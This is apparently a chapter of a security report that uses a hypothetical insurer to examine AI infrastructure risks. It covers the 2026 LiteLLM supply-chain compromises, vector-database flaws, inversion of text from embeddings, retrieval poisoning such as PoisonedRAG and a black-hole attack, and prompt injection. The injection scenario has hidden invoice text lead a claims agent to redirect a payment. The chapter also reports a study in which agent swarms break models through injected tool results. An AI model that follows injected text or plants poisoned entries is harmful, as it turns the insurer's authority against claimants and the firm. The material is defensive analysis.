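The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, an Aqua Security tool that checks software for known weaknesses. LiteLLM ran Trivy as part of its build process. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* traces the attack to late February, when an intruder stole an access token from the Trivy project. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and started replacing its credentials. It did not replace them all at once, and later acknowledged that the attackers may have seen the new ones.

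On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to alter the Trivy scanner. Users of Trivy's automated version request it by a tag, a version label that the project can move from one piece of code to another. TeamPCP pointed 76 of the 77 tags at malicious code. The altered scanner stole secrets from the machine it ran on, then scanned and reported results as normal.

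*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's own account, lists three weaknesses in the company's build process that led to the theft. The build did not pin Trivy to a fixed version, so it accepted whatever version was current. Every step of the build shared one environment. That environment also held long-lived credentials for publishing releases, which a scanner does not need to read.

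On 24 March the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload two releases directly to PyPI. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC, and its malicious code ran when the gateway started. Version 1.82.8 followed thirteen minutes later with an extra file that Python runs whenever it starts, even for a program that never uses LiteLLM. Datadog Security Labs points out that the attackers had compromised the real project, so checking the spelling of the package name would not have revealed the attack.

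A programming mistake exposed the malware. At 10:58, six minutes after the upload of version 1.82.8, an engineer's computer at the AI company FutureSearch installed it automatically because a plug-in needed LiteLLM. The malware's start-up file launched a second copy of Python, which ran the same file and launched a third, and so on until the machine crashed. The engineer investigated with Claude Code, and the company reported the malware to PyPI. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) notes that LiteLLM's public code repository contained no matching release. Trend Micro estimates that without the crash, the malware could have run unnoticed for days or weeks.

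The attackers also tried to slow the response. Hundreds of automated comments buried the public warning on GitHub, and someone used the project owner's account to close it.

The malware looked for more than 50 kinds of secret. It took passwords, keys for cloud services and databases, cryptocurrency wallets, and the keys to every model provider configured on the machine. If it found cloud credentials, it used them to request more secrets from the provider's secrets storage. It encrypted the results and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. On many machines it also installed a backdoor program that checked the attackers' server for new software every 50 minutes. Trend Micro found code for spreading across a Kubernetes cluster but no confirmed case of it working.

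### How long, how many and who

The exposure lasted about 40 minutes according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), 46 minutes according to FutureSearch and roughly three hours according to Trend Micro. PyPI's figure of 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine deserves the most weight because PyPI runs the index. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to investigate, and organisations checking their own machines should use that wider window.

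The two download counts differ mostly because they cover different lengths of time. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* reports 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes, or about 1,000 a minute, while PyPI reports more than 119,000 over a longer period, or about 780 a minute. Neither figure is a count of victims, because automated build systems may download the same package many times a day.

In August the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack had exposed more than 2,500 organisations, including Nvidia, Samsung and the London Stock Exchange Group. It based the estimate on stolen data that the attackers had left in public view (paddo, 2026, *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies*). CloudSEK says that its figures reconstruct the exposure and need independent checking (SC Media, 2026, *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations*). An organisation's presence on CloudSEK's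 list therefore does not establish that anyone used its credentials.

The second figure in the estimate is even less certain. SC Media and paddo report more than 430,000 build pipelines, the automated systems that assemble and test software, whereas SOCRadar reports about 434,000 files from such systems. One pipeline can produce many files, so the two descriptions imply very different amounts of damage. Corgea (2026), another security company, also cautions against reading too much into the August numbers. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* (2026) gives an early figure of 500,000 stolen credentials but doesn't explain how they were counted.

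Few victims have identified themselves. FutureSearch, one of them, reports minimal damage and no leak of user data. The recruiting company Mercor also confirmed at the end of March that the compromise had affected it. Victims have reasons to stay quiet, and some may never have found out, so the short list does not mean the attack did little harm.

### One gateway, many accounts

A program that uses LiteLLM as a library can supply a single key with each request. According to Trend Micro, most organisations in production instead run it as a central gateway, which holds the keys to every provider they use. The gateway lets an organisation set budgets, record requests and change keys in one place, but an attacker who breaks into it could steal all the keys.

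Suppose the claims desk's gateway holds keys to three model providers and runs on a cloud server that can read the insurer's secrets storage. A malicious package in the gateway would expose all three provider accounts and every credential the server can request. According to Trend Micro, a thief with stolen model keys can, among other things, run models at the victim's expense and, with some providers, read past conversations. At an insurer, those conversations may contain medical reports.

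The insurer can limit how many accounts it loses by restricting what the gateway's machine can reach. It could give the gateway its own server with no access to other secrets, use separate keys for separate tasks and set a spending limit on each key. The gateway would still need working keys, and malware on that server could steal them.

The repair takes longer than removing the package because, as SOCRadar notes, a copied credential works until someone replaces it. The insurer should cancel the old keys at once but put new ones only on a rebuilt machine, because a backdoor left on the old machine could steal them too. Aqua gave TeamPCP a similar opportunity in March when it did not fully replace its credentials.

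### The signed malware of October 2026

LiteLLM changed its release process after March. *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* (Dholakia) describes isolated environments for scans and tests, a separate repository for releases, and signed container images. LiteLLM also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which gives the release system a short-lived token for each upload, so there is no permanent token to steal. These measures addressed the weaknesses that TeamPCP had exploited.

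*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) reconstructs how another attacker got in by a different route in October. On 27 May someone at the company published a file containing an administrator's key to an internal system for AI agents. The team deleted the file within about three hours but forgot to cancel the key. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the agent system, which held a GitHub token belonging to an owner of the LiteLLM organisation. The company had meant the agents to propose code changes, which requires much narrower permissions.

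With the owner's token, the attacker could override the protections on LiteLLM's code. The attacker changed the release system to accept code from "Berri-AI", an imitation of the company's GitHub name, "BerriAI". A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office, but the company had relaxed this rule that week to publish fixes faster. The attacker started the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. On 21 October, the official system built, signed and published version 1.107.0.

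The malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0 release stayed on PyPI for an hour and three-quarters. The infected container images were available for almost an hour longer because the team had to wake the people who could remove them. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) reports that the tags "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to infected images, so customers who had chosen the stable version could get the malware too. The malware copied the provider keys directly from the gateway's database.

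The cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the release, as cited in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the credentials could run. Criminals use such accounts to run models at the owner's expense. An insurer that learned of the attack the next morning would have been too late to prevent the attacker from using the credentials. By late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

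### What each precaution would have done

The table tests four common precautions against the two attacks. It assumes that an organisation already had each one in place and applied it to every copy of LiteLLM, including copies that other software installed.

| Precaution | March releases | October release |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version with a checksum | Blocked, unless someone updated the pin that day | Blocked, with the same exception |
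| Signature check | Blocked only if LiteLLM had signed its packages with a key that the scanner could not reach | Accepted |
| Internal mirror that copies automatically | Accepted | Accepted |
| Internal mirror with a review of each release | Blocked until review | Blocked until review |
| Three-day delay | Blocked | Blocked |

LiteLLM's official container image escaped infection in March because its packages were pinned. FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* examined 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM and found that 283 had version rules that excluded the bad releases, while 1,671 had no pin. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of all LiteLLM installations took the newest version.

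Pinning a dependency does not protect users if an attacker can change what the pin refers to. Users who had pinned Trivy to a version tag still received the malicious code, because TeamPCP had moved the tags. PyPI recommends a lock file, which lists every package that an application needs, including indirect ones, with a checksum for each. A list of version numbers alone does not qualify. An insurer that pins only the packages it chose itself could have installed LiteLLM through a plug-in, as FutureSearch did.

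In March the attackers uploaded their files directly to PyPI, so a customer who required a valid LiteLLM signature would have rejected them. But if the signing key had been in the shared build environment with the other credentials, the altered scanner could have stolen it too. In November LiteLLM moved to keyless signing, which leaves no stored key to steal. This would not have helped in October, because the attacker controlled the system that does the signing.

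An internal mirror is a copy of outside packages or models that an organisation keeps for its own use. A mirror that copies new releases automatically also copies any malware in them, and may keep supplying it after PyPI has removed the original. FutureSearch advised users to clear their package caches for this reason. A mirror that admits only reviewed releases would have kept out both attacks while the public sources were infected, unless the reviewer missed malware that nobody had yet reported. For models, a mirror also protects against deleted accounts and re-registered names, and keeps a known copy to compare against after an incident.

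Waiting three days before installing the releases would have been enough both times, because PyPI removed the packages within three hours. PyPI recommends such a delay, which it calls a dependency cooldown. The method relies on somebody else finding the malware first. In March, that happened because a laptop crashed after installing the release within minutes of its upload. If everyone had waited, no such crash would have revealed the malware. Security researchers scan new uploads for PyPI without waiting for users to install them, but better-written malware might still have stayed up for more than three days.

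Delaying updates also leaves known flaws open. LiteLLM (2026) argues that attackers with AI agents can use a published fix to work out how to attack everyone who has not yet installed it. The company is therefore setting up a private registry to distribute fixes for the most severe flaws before they become public. Two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the delay for security fixes by default. An insurer could do the same for its gateway if it first runs the new version on an isolated machine that holds no real keys. This test would have contained either LiteLLM attack but might not have revealed it, because malware that steals credentials can leave the gateway working normally.

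## Vector databases: exposure, reconstruction and planted entries

The ingestion pipeline stores the text of a claimant's letter and its embeddings in the vector database, alongside the insurer's own guidelines. Attackers can copy the database's contents or add entries that appear in other people's search results. Even if they steal only the embeddings, they can often reconstruct much of the text.

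### How a similarity search works

An embedding can be drawn as an arrow. Most vector databases compare two arrows by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. To calculate it, the database multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the results and divides by the lengths of both arrows:

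cosine similarity = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂) / (length of q × length of d)

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and the embedding model turns the query "burst pipe under the sink" into (3, 4). The length of this vector is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

| Stored entry | Embedding | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape of water | (4, 3) | (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) | 0.96 |
| Storm damage | (12, 5) | (36 + 20) / (5 × 13) | 0.86 |
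| Vet's fees | (4, −3) | (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) | 0.00 |

The database returns "escape of water" first. The score depends only on direction, so an entry at (8, 6) would also score 0.96. If "vet's fees" were the only entry, the database would return it unless the developer had set a minimum score.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and comparing a query with every entry in a large database would take too long. The database therefore builds an index, a structure that lets it check only the most likely matches. "The index" can also mean the whole searchable collection.

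The original source files usually stay in a document store. However, the language model requires text as input, so many deployments keep the text of each passage beside its embedding in the vector database. Anyone who copies such a database gets the text without decoding the embeddings.

### Embeddings compared with encryption, hashing and anonymisation

Anyone who has a text's embedding and access to the same embedding model can test whether a guessed text produces the same numbers. People sometimes assume that an embedding protects text as encryption would, because it looks like a meaningless row of numbers, but it has no key to keep others from testing their guesses.

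A small change to a text changes its embedding only slightly, so an attacker trying to reconstruct the text can tell when a guess is getting closer. An attacker can't do this with a cryptographic hash, because the hash of a close guess is no more similar to the target than the hash of a distant one.

Embedding a text does not anonymise it, because the model does not remove the details that identify a person. If a letter names a claimant and her illness, both can affect the numbers in its embedding.

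### Databases open to the internet

A vector database is easiest to read when it has no login. Chroma, a popular open-source product, does not require a login unless the owner turns it on. In April 2025 the security company UpGuard (2025) found 1,170 Chroma databases on the internet and asked each for a list of its collections, then for their contents. It received data from 406, and the rest either required a login or held nothing.

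Most of the 406 looked like experiments. Some were in real use, including several with information about rental flats and hotels in India and one with customer-support conversations. The most serious leak involved personal data about people who make designs for the software company Canva. Anonymous visitors could often change data as well as read it. UpGuard showed this by replacing correct documents with ones that sent users to an attacker's site.

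Scans from 2026 show that the problem persists but give no comparable count. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* describes an open database running Qdrant, another open-source product, with over a hundred pages of internal documents about uranium mining. Sabin's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026) reports that the search company Censys found that AI-related infrastructure exposed on the internet had grown by 63 per cent in nine months. Paganini's *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN counted 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which only 2 per cent required a login at the web-connection level.

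The Censys and Mysterium figures cover many kinds of AI system, so they cannot be compared with UpGuard's count of 1,170. An exposed system may also hold nothing of value, which was true of most of the Chroma databases. An insurer can check whether its own database is exposed by trying to connect to it from outside the network without a password.

### The Chroma flaw

A login protects a server only if the server checks it before acting on a request. A request to create a collection in Chroma can name an embedding model for the server to download from Hugging Face, and can include the setting that allows the model's repository to run its own code. Chroma's Python server acted on both instructions before checking who had sent the request.

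Tonglet (2026) describes in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* how his colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer exploited the flaw, CVE-2026-45829. They put a model containing their own code on Hugging Face and sent Chroma a request that named it, without credentials. The server downloaded the model and ran the code before rejecting the request, so from outside it looked like a failed call. By then the researchers controlled the server process and could read its keys, settings and stored data.

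HiddenLayer found that 73 per cent of the Chroma databases it could see on the internet ran version 1.0.0 or later, the versions with the flaw. SecurityWeek's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability Can Lead to Server Takeover* reports this as the share of deployments affected, which is probably too high because it includes any that run Chroma's other server, which is written in the programming language Rust and does not have the flaw. The official container images have used the Rust server since version 1.0.0, and the version number does not show which server a database runs.

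Chroma had not fixed the flaw months after its disclosure. HiddenLayer first wrote to the company in February 2026 and published its findings in May after getting no reply. According to SecurityWeek, an independent researcher says he reported the same flaw in November 2025 and also heard nothing. The security company Hadrian found the vulnerable code in version 1.5.9, and in mid-November 2026 OSV's *Vulnerability Database*, a public catalogue of software flaws, still listed no fix. Owners can protect themselves by switching to the Rust server. Those who keep the Python server should let only trusted machines connect to it.

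Moving the login check to the right place would not be enough, because a logged-in user with permission to update a collection can make the server load a malicious model in the same way, according to HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2026). An intruder with one such user's password could therefore take over the server. The complete fix is to stop letting users supply the settings that make this possible.

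### The Milvus and Qdrant flaws

Milvus, another open-source vector database, had a flaw with similar consequences, CVE-2026-26190. Milvus accepts connections on several ports (numbered entrances to a server) and uses port 9091 for monitoring. According to OSV's *GHSA-7ppg-37fh-vcr6* (2026), this port also let people manage data and users without logging in, even if the owner had turned on logins for the main port. A debugging feature on the same port accepted a default password that anyone could look up.

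An outsider who could reach the port could read storage keys, add or delete data, create user accounts and shut the service down. Milvus fixed the flaw in versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10, but any accounts an attacker has already created and any keys they have stolen will still work after an upgrade. An insurer whose port was open to the internet should therefore check the list of users and replace the keys once it has upgraded.

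A smaller flaw in Qdrant, fixed in version 1.16.0, let users with read-only access add text to files elsewhere on the server, according to *CVE-2026-25628 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

### The intrusion at Qdrant Cloud

Many organisations pay a provider to run their vector database, which spares them the upgrades but makes them depend on the provider's security. Antipov (2026), in *Qdrant взломана. Хакеры захватили административный доступ к облаку*, reports that intruders broke into Qdrant's hosted service in late November 2026. They used stolen credentials for Qdrant's internal automation to gain administrator access to part of the management system, where they found credentials for the systems that run customers' databases.

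Qdrant noticed the intrusion on 3 December, when a change to database credentials disrupted its web console and programming interface for 45 minutes that afternoon. The company has not confirmed that anyone copied data from customers' databases. The intruders also had credentials that could read the user directory, and because Qdrant kept no log of such reads, it cannot rule out that they copied names and email addresses.

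Qdrant also told its customers to replace their keys, check their logs for unfamiliar connections and look for unexpected changes in their data. Such changes are hard to find without an earlier copy for comparison, because a planted passage looks like any other.

On 6 December the company replaced machines in one region. Qdrant's *Security maintenance* (2026) told customers there to expect about 30 minutes without service, even if their database ran on several machines. The notice does not mention the break-in, though the timing suggests a connection.

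### Recovering text from embeddings

A thief may get the embeddings but not the text, perhaps because the insurer keeps the passages in a separate store. The thief can then use an inversion attack to try to reconstruct the text from the embeddings.

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced vec2text, the best-known method for reconstructing text from embeddings. A trained model makes a first guess at the text. The attacker embeds the guess and compares the result with the stolen embedding. A second model uses the difference to correct the guess, and the attacker repeats these steps until the two embeddings nearly match.

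Vec2text recovered 92 per cent of 32-token texts, about two short sentences each, word for word. For 128-token texts embedded with a different model, from OpenAI, the share fell to 8 per cent. Even inexact recovery could reveal enough for blackmail. In a test on clinical notes, the researchers recovered only 26 per cent of the notes exactly but 89 per cent of patients' full names.

Vec2text requires many queries to the embedding model that produced the stolen embeddings, plus a large amount of training text. Later attacks need less. In *ALGEN*, Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025) trained a model to turn their own embeddings back into text, then used texts whose stolen embeddings they already knew to work out how to convert the rest into that form. One pair of text and embedding was enough for a partial reconstruction, and results stopped improving at about 1,000 pairs. A claimant who steals the insurer's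 database already has one pair if he can find the entry for his own letter.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) needed no matching pairs and no access to the original embedding model in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Different embedding models tend to arrange the same ideas in similar patterns, so the researchers could learn to translate between them by lining up the patterns. With some pairs of models, they extracted information from as many as 80 per cent of a set of company emails. This figure counts emails that leaked some information, which is much easier to achieve than recovering the exact words, so it is not comparable with vec2text's 92 per cent. Even so, keeping the name of the embedding model secret is poor protection.

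### Are embeddings sensitive data?

Some organisations treat embeddings as harmless by-products and protect them less carefully than the source documents. The argument for this is that nobody can read an embedding, and that reconstruction gets much less accurate as passages get longer. A claims desk may well use passages of several hundred tokens, which an attacker is unlikely to recover word for word.

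The results on patients' names undermine this argument, since a reconstruction can be full of mistakes and still reveal who has which illness. An attacker may not need to reconstruct anything. To find out whether the database contains a letter about a particular person's epilepsy, he can embed a sentence saying that the person has epilepsy and look for a close match. Embeddings of confidential text deserve the same protection as the text itself, though embeddings of published policy wordings don't need it.

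Disguising embeddings gives limited protection. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviews two earlier defences. One adds random noise to each embedding, but noise strong enough to stop an attacker also spoils the search results. The other multiplies every embedding by a secret number. This changes each embedding's length but not its direction, so an attacker can undo it by setting every length to 1.

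Their own defence uses a language model to write several questions that each document could answer. The database stores embeddings of these questions instead of the document's embedding, and a separate table links each question to its document. A thief who inverts the embeddings gets the questions. The researchers attacked this system with vec2text and measured how much the recovered words overlapped with the original document. The overlap averaged 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, rising to 0.34 when the attacker knew how the defence worked. Searches worked about as well as without the defence.

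The remaining overlap will include common words such as "the", but a generated question can still give away a secret. "Does the policy cover Mrs Hill's epilepsy drugs?" reveals nearly as much as the letter. If the database also stores the passages, a thief can read them without inverting the embeddings. It is sound practice to store the text separately and encrypt it with keys that the database provider does not hold. The embeddings are harder to encrypt because the database has to calculate with them, so they usually need a strict limit on who can connect.

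### How a planted document wins a search

An attacker who wants to change answers needs to get something into the database. This is easy at the claims desk, because the pipeline adds every claimant's letter.

According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a planted text must have an embedding close enough to the victim's question for the database to return it, and its content must cause the language model to give the attacker's answer. A simple way to do both is to start the text with the expected question and follow it with a plausible false answer. For example, a letter might contain the question "What is the excess for a burst pipe?" followed by a false statement that the insurer abolished the excess last year.

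*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on collections with millions of texts. With five planted texts for each question, the system gave the attacker's answer about 90 per cent of the time. The size of the collection gave little protection, because a search returns a fixed number of passages. If the language model reads the top five, an attacker needs only five texts that match the question better than the rest of the collection does.

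The attacker has to guess the question, but this is less of an obstacle at an insurer than it would be for a general search engine, because claims handlers ask many predictable questions. If the agent searches every letter, a false statement about the excess in one letter can affect everybody's claims. It affects only the writer's own claim if the agent can retrieve letters only from the claim it is working on.

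### The black-hole attack

*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works even if the attacker doesn't know what users will search for. It is called the black-hole attack because a few entries planted near the centre of the collection attract a large share of all searches.

It relies on the fact that, when embeddings contain many numbers, a typical entry is closer to the centre than to another typical entry. Suppose each of the *d* numbers in an embedding varies independently around an average of zero, with a variance of 1. The squared distance between two random entries is then about 2*d*, while the squared distance from an entry to the centre is about *d*.

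This is true in any number of dimensions. What changes is how much the distances vary.

| Numbers in each embedding | Average squared distance to another entry | Typical variation (standard deviation) | Average squared distance to the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 89 | 1,000 |

With ten numbers per entry, the centre is only about one standard deviation closer than an average entry, so in a collection of thousands, many entries will be closer still. With a thousand numbers, the centre is eleven standard deviations closer. Real entries are almost never at the centre, so an entry that an attacker plants there will be closer than practically all of them. In simulations, Li and colleagues found almost no effect with ten numbers and a strong one from a hundred upwards.

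In a real collection, documents about burst pipes form one cluster and documents about pets another, and the centre of the whole collection may be far from both. When the researchers put all their planted entries at that centre, the entries took up about 30 per cent of the top ten results. The researchers then used a standard program to divide the collection into more than 3,000 clusters and put planted entries at the centre of each.

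The paper tested this version on public sets of questions and documents with three embedding models, adding one planted entry for every hundred genuine ones. Planted entries filled 65 to 81 per cent of the top ten results on HotpotQA and 30 to 58 per cent on MS MARCO, depending on the model and index type. The paper's headline success rate of up to 94.4 per cent counts any query with at least one planted entry in its top ten results.

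The poisoning affected answers less than it affected searches. When a question-answering system used the poisoned HotpotQA database, its score for matching the correct answers fell from 51.8 to 37.0. On MuSiQue, a harder set, it fell from 23.2 to 7.5. Re-sorting the search results with a second model before passing them on did not solve the problem.

### What the attacker needs

A copy of a tenth of the database was enough to find cluster centres where planted entries filled 62 per cent of the top ten places on HotpotQA. The attack also worked without any copy when the researchers collected questions from other public datasets, embedded them with the same model as the target and put the planted entries at the centres of those clusters. Questions resemble one another more than they resemble documents, so an entry placed among them is closer to a new question than most documents are.

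On 10 of 14 datasets, this put planted entries in more than 30 per cent of the top ten places. In a collection of 138 million documents the figure was 82 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for the version that used the database's own entries. The four failures were on datasets whose questions and documents had very similar embeddings, as happens, for example, when users search a collection of questions for another question.

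One limit on the attack is the number of entries the attacker must plant. One per cent means 2,000 entries for a claims desk with 200,000 passages, and more than a million for a database of 138 million documents. An insurer that watches how fast its database grows should notice either.

The attacker also has to write the embeddings directly. A claimant who sends in a letter can't do that, because the insurer's embedding model calculates them from the text. An intruder could do it through a database with no login or an unpatched Milvus server. An attacker could also plant entries in a public dataset that comes with ready-made embeddings, which some organisations download to avoid computing their own. In tests on three such datasets, planted entries made up more than 70 per cent of the top ten results.

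### Defences against planted entries

Li and colleagues tried several defences. Three transform the embeddings so that central entries appear in fewer search results. Another uses a sample of stored entries as test queries, counts how often each entry appears in the results and deletes those that appear more than twice as often as the median. The table gives the results for HotpotQA, where planted entries filled 77 per cent of the top ten places before any defence.

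| Defence | Top ten places still held by planted entries | Correct results the search still finds |
|---|---|---|
| Z-score normalisation | 83 per cent | 86 per cent |
| Centring and rescaling (CL2) | 2 per cent | 59 per cent |
| noHub | 1 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Deleting entries that appear too often | 7 per cent | 96 per cent |

Normalisation did not weaken the attack, and noHub made the search useless. CL2 stopped the attack but lost about two in five correct results, which a claims desk could hardly accept. Deleting entries that test queries return too often looks by far the best option, and with a fast index the queries take only seconds. But it failed when the attacker had worked from public questions, reducing the planted share only from 93 to 92 per cent. The test queries come from the stored documents, whereas the planted entries are close to users' questions. Real questions from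 the insurer's own logs might make better test queries.

Inspecting the text does not help much either, because the attacker can attach any text to a planted embedding, including well-written text with a plausible source. But the stored embedding does not match that text, so an insurer that embeds the text again with the same model should get very different numbers. The insurer can check a random sample instead of every entry. If 1 per cent of the entries are planted, a sample of 500 has a less than 1 per cent chance of missing them all.

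This check would not catch the false statement about the excess, because the statement's embedding matches its text. The insurer has to guard against that kind of planted document by controlling which sources the agent can draw answers from. It could keep its guidelines and claimants' letters in separate collections and let the agent take rules only from the guidelines. An attacker would then need permission to edit the guidelines.

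### How documents lose their permissions

Each file in a document store usually has a list of people who may open it, which might, for example, exclude ordinary claims handlers from the fraud team's notes. To build a searchable collection, the ingestion pipeline normally logs in with an account that can read every file. It copies the text and splits it into passages, but it does not copy the access list unless somebody has programmed it to.

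When a handler later asks about a claim, the agent searches the database using its own account. Because that account has permission, the database returns the nearest passages, which may include the fraud team's suspicions about the claimant. The language model then includes these in a summary, and the handler may not realise that they came from a restricted file.

The usual remedy is to store a label with each passage, such as the claim number and the teams that may read it, and have the database exclude forbidden passages before it searches for the nearest ones. If the software filters the results after the search, all ten may be forbidden, and the handler gets nothing even though permitted passages exist. Telling the language model not to reveal restricted passages is much weaker, because the model has already received the text and a cleverly worded question may draw it out.

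Permission labels also go out of date. If an employee leaves the fraud team on Monday and the pipeline copies permissions only on Sundays, she can search the team's notes for another six days. Checking each result against current permissions in the document store during the search avoids this delay, but it slows every search, and search stops working if the document store fails.

The labels protect data only if the database enforces them. OSV's *CVE-2026-45830* (2026) describes a flaw that lets any logged-in user of Chroma's Python server read, change or delete the data of any tenant, meaning a customer or department with its own separate area. OSV's *CVE-2026-45831* (2026) describes a related flaw in one of Chroma's permission systems, which checks whether a user may perform an action but not whose data the permission covers. A handler with permission to delete a claims passage could also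 delete one from the personnel files.

Some products that contain Chroma do not have this problem. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832*, which covers a third flaw of this kind, explains that the company's AI products include an affected version of Chroma but do not run the vulnerable server by default.

### What deletion requires

Suppose a claimant exercises a legal right to have the insurer erase a medical report. Deleting the file from the document store leaves the converted text, the passages and their embeddings in place, and the agent can still retrieve them. To find them all, the insurer needs lineage records, the simplest being a file identifier that the pipeline attaches to every passage. Searching for the claimant's name instead would miss a page that says only "the patient".

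Many vector databases don't erase a deleted entry immediately. They first mark it as deleted, so that searches skip it, and clear it from the disk later. The insurer should find out when that happens, and whether copies on other machines are cleared on the same schedule. Text from the report may also remain in the gateway's logs, the hosted model provider's records, claim summaries and an agent's memory.

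When an insurer restores last month's backup of the database, it also restores every report it has deleted since. It needs a list of deleted identifiers, stored outside the database and without the files' contents, so that staff can repeat the deletions before anyone searches the restored copy. After an attack, staff can use the same list to keep out entries that an intruder planted.

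## Agentic workflows: delegated authority, connected tools and memory

A false rule in a claimant's letter can lead the claims desk's agent to give a wrong answer. The agent can also edit claims, so a sentence in the same letter might lead it to change one.

In an agentic workflow, the model chooses and carries out the steps, so text from an outsider can affect what it does with the insurer's authority. An agent that reads the plumber's invoice for the burst pipe can then take any action its tools allow, which may include editing the bank details. A fixed script would only copy the total into the claim and mark the claim as assessed. It might copy the wrong total, but nothing on the invoice could make it edit the bank details, because its programmer wrote no such step. A chatbot might misread the invoice and give the handler bad advice, but the handler would still make every change.

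### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. In the classic example, a compiler, which turns source code into working software, has permission to write to its owner's billing file. A user without access to that file names it as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrites the bills. The operating system allows this because the compiler has permission.

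An agent can become a confused deputy through prompt injection, which is text in a model's input that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes these attacks to the fact that language models cannot reliably tell trusted instructions from outside content. Agents are more exposed than chatbots because they repeatedly read their tools' output and use it to decide what to do next.

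Older software can guard well against this kind of confusion, for example by sending a database its command and a customer's name separately, so that the name never runs as a command, whatever it contains. Agents have no equally firm boundary between data and commands. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) points out that agents use natural language as data, as control logic and for communication between their parts.

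Suppose a dishonest claimant adds an instruction for the claims assistant to the plumber's invoice, in white type on a white background. The instruction is to replace the plumber's bank details with those of another account.

| Stage | What happens | Why the usual checks pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile attachment | The claimant uploads the invoice, and the converter extracts all its text, including the white line. | The file contains no malware. |
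| Reading | The agent opens the invoice to check the amount, so the line enters the model's input beside the insurer's instructions. | The agent has permission to read the file. |
| Tool call | The model treats the line as part of its task and requests the new bank details. | The agent's credential is valid and covers that field. |
| Altered claim | The claims system saves the new account, and the agent proposes a payment to it. | The log correctly names the agent as the author of the change. |

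The claimant had no permission to edit the claim but did not need it, because the checks cover only whether the agent may act, not what prompted the action. Replacing the agent's credential afterwards would not help, because nobody stole it. The insurer has to find every change the agent made after reading the invoice, which it can do only if the log links each change to the text in the model's input at the time.

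An attacker can plant text in an uploaded file, and *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) also lists tool descriptions, tool results and the agent's memory as places to plant it.

### How well current models resist

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested seven models in 100 invented scenarios. Each scenario gave the model tools from two unrelated fields. In one, the user wanted to book a tutoring session, and the model also had a tool for recording blood pressure. The researchers planted text in the last tool result before the model's next step. They counted the attack as successful only if the model then called the unrelated tool with almost exactly the values the attacker wanted.

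The attacker was a group of sixteen AI agents, in eight teams of two. They could see what the target model did, share notes and copy one another's best attempts. They had up to 320 attempts at each scenario. The table gives the results for the strongest attacker, which ran on Gemini 4 Argon.

| Target model | Scenarios that withstood 150 attempts | Scenarios that withstood every attempt |
|---|---|---|
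| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 1 |

When the attackers ran on the three Gemini Flash models instead, Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios. A perfect score may therefore reflect a weak attacker. The stronger attacker was better at making the unwanted tool call look like a required step in the user's task. At the claims desk, a dishonest claimant might say that the agent must change the bank details before it can pay the plumber.

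These figures probably overstate the danger to a well-run system. Google had switched off the defences that normally surround its models, and a claimant could hardly upload 320 versions of an invoice unnoticed. He could test them at home on the same public model, but without the insurer's instructions and tools. The injected actions were also harmless, and models may be more likely to resist harmful ones. The researchers chose harmless actions to measure whether a model sticks to its user's task, not whether it recognises danger.

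In a smaller test on Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's external defences on, one of the weaker attackers, running on GLM-5.3, still succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

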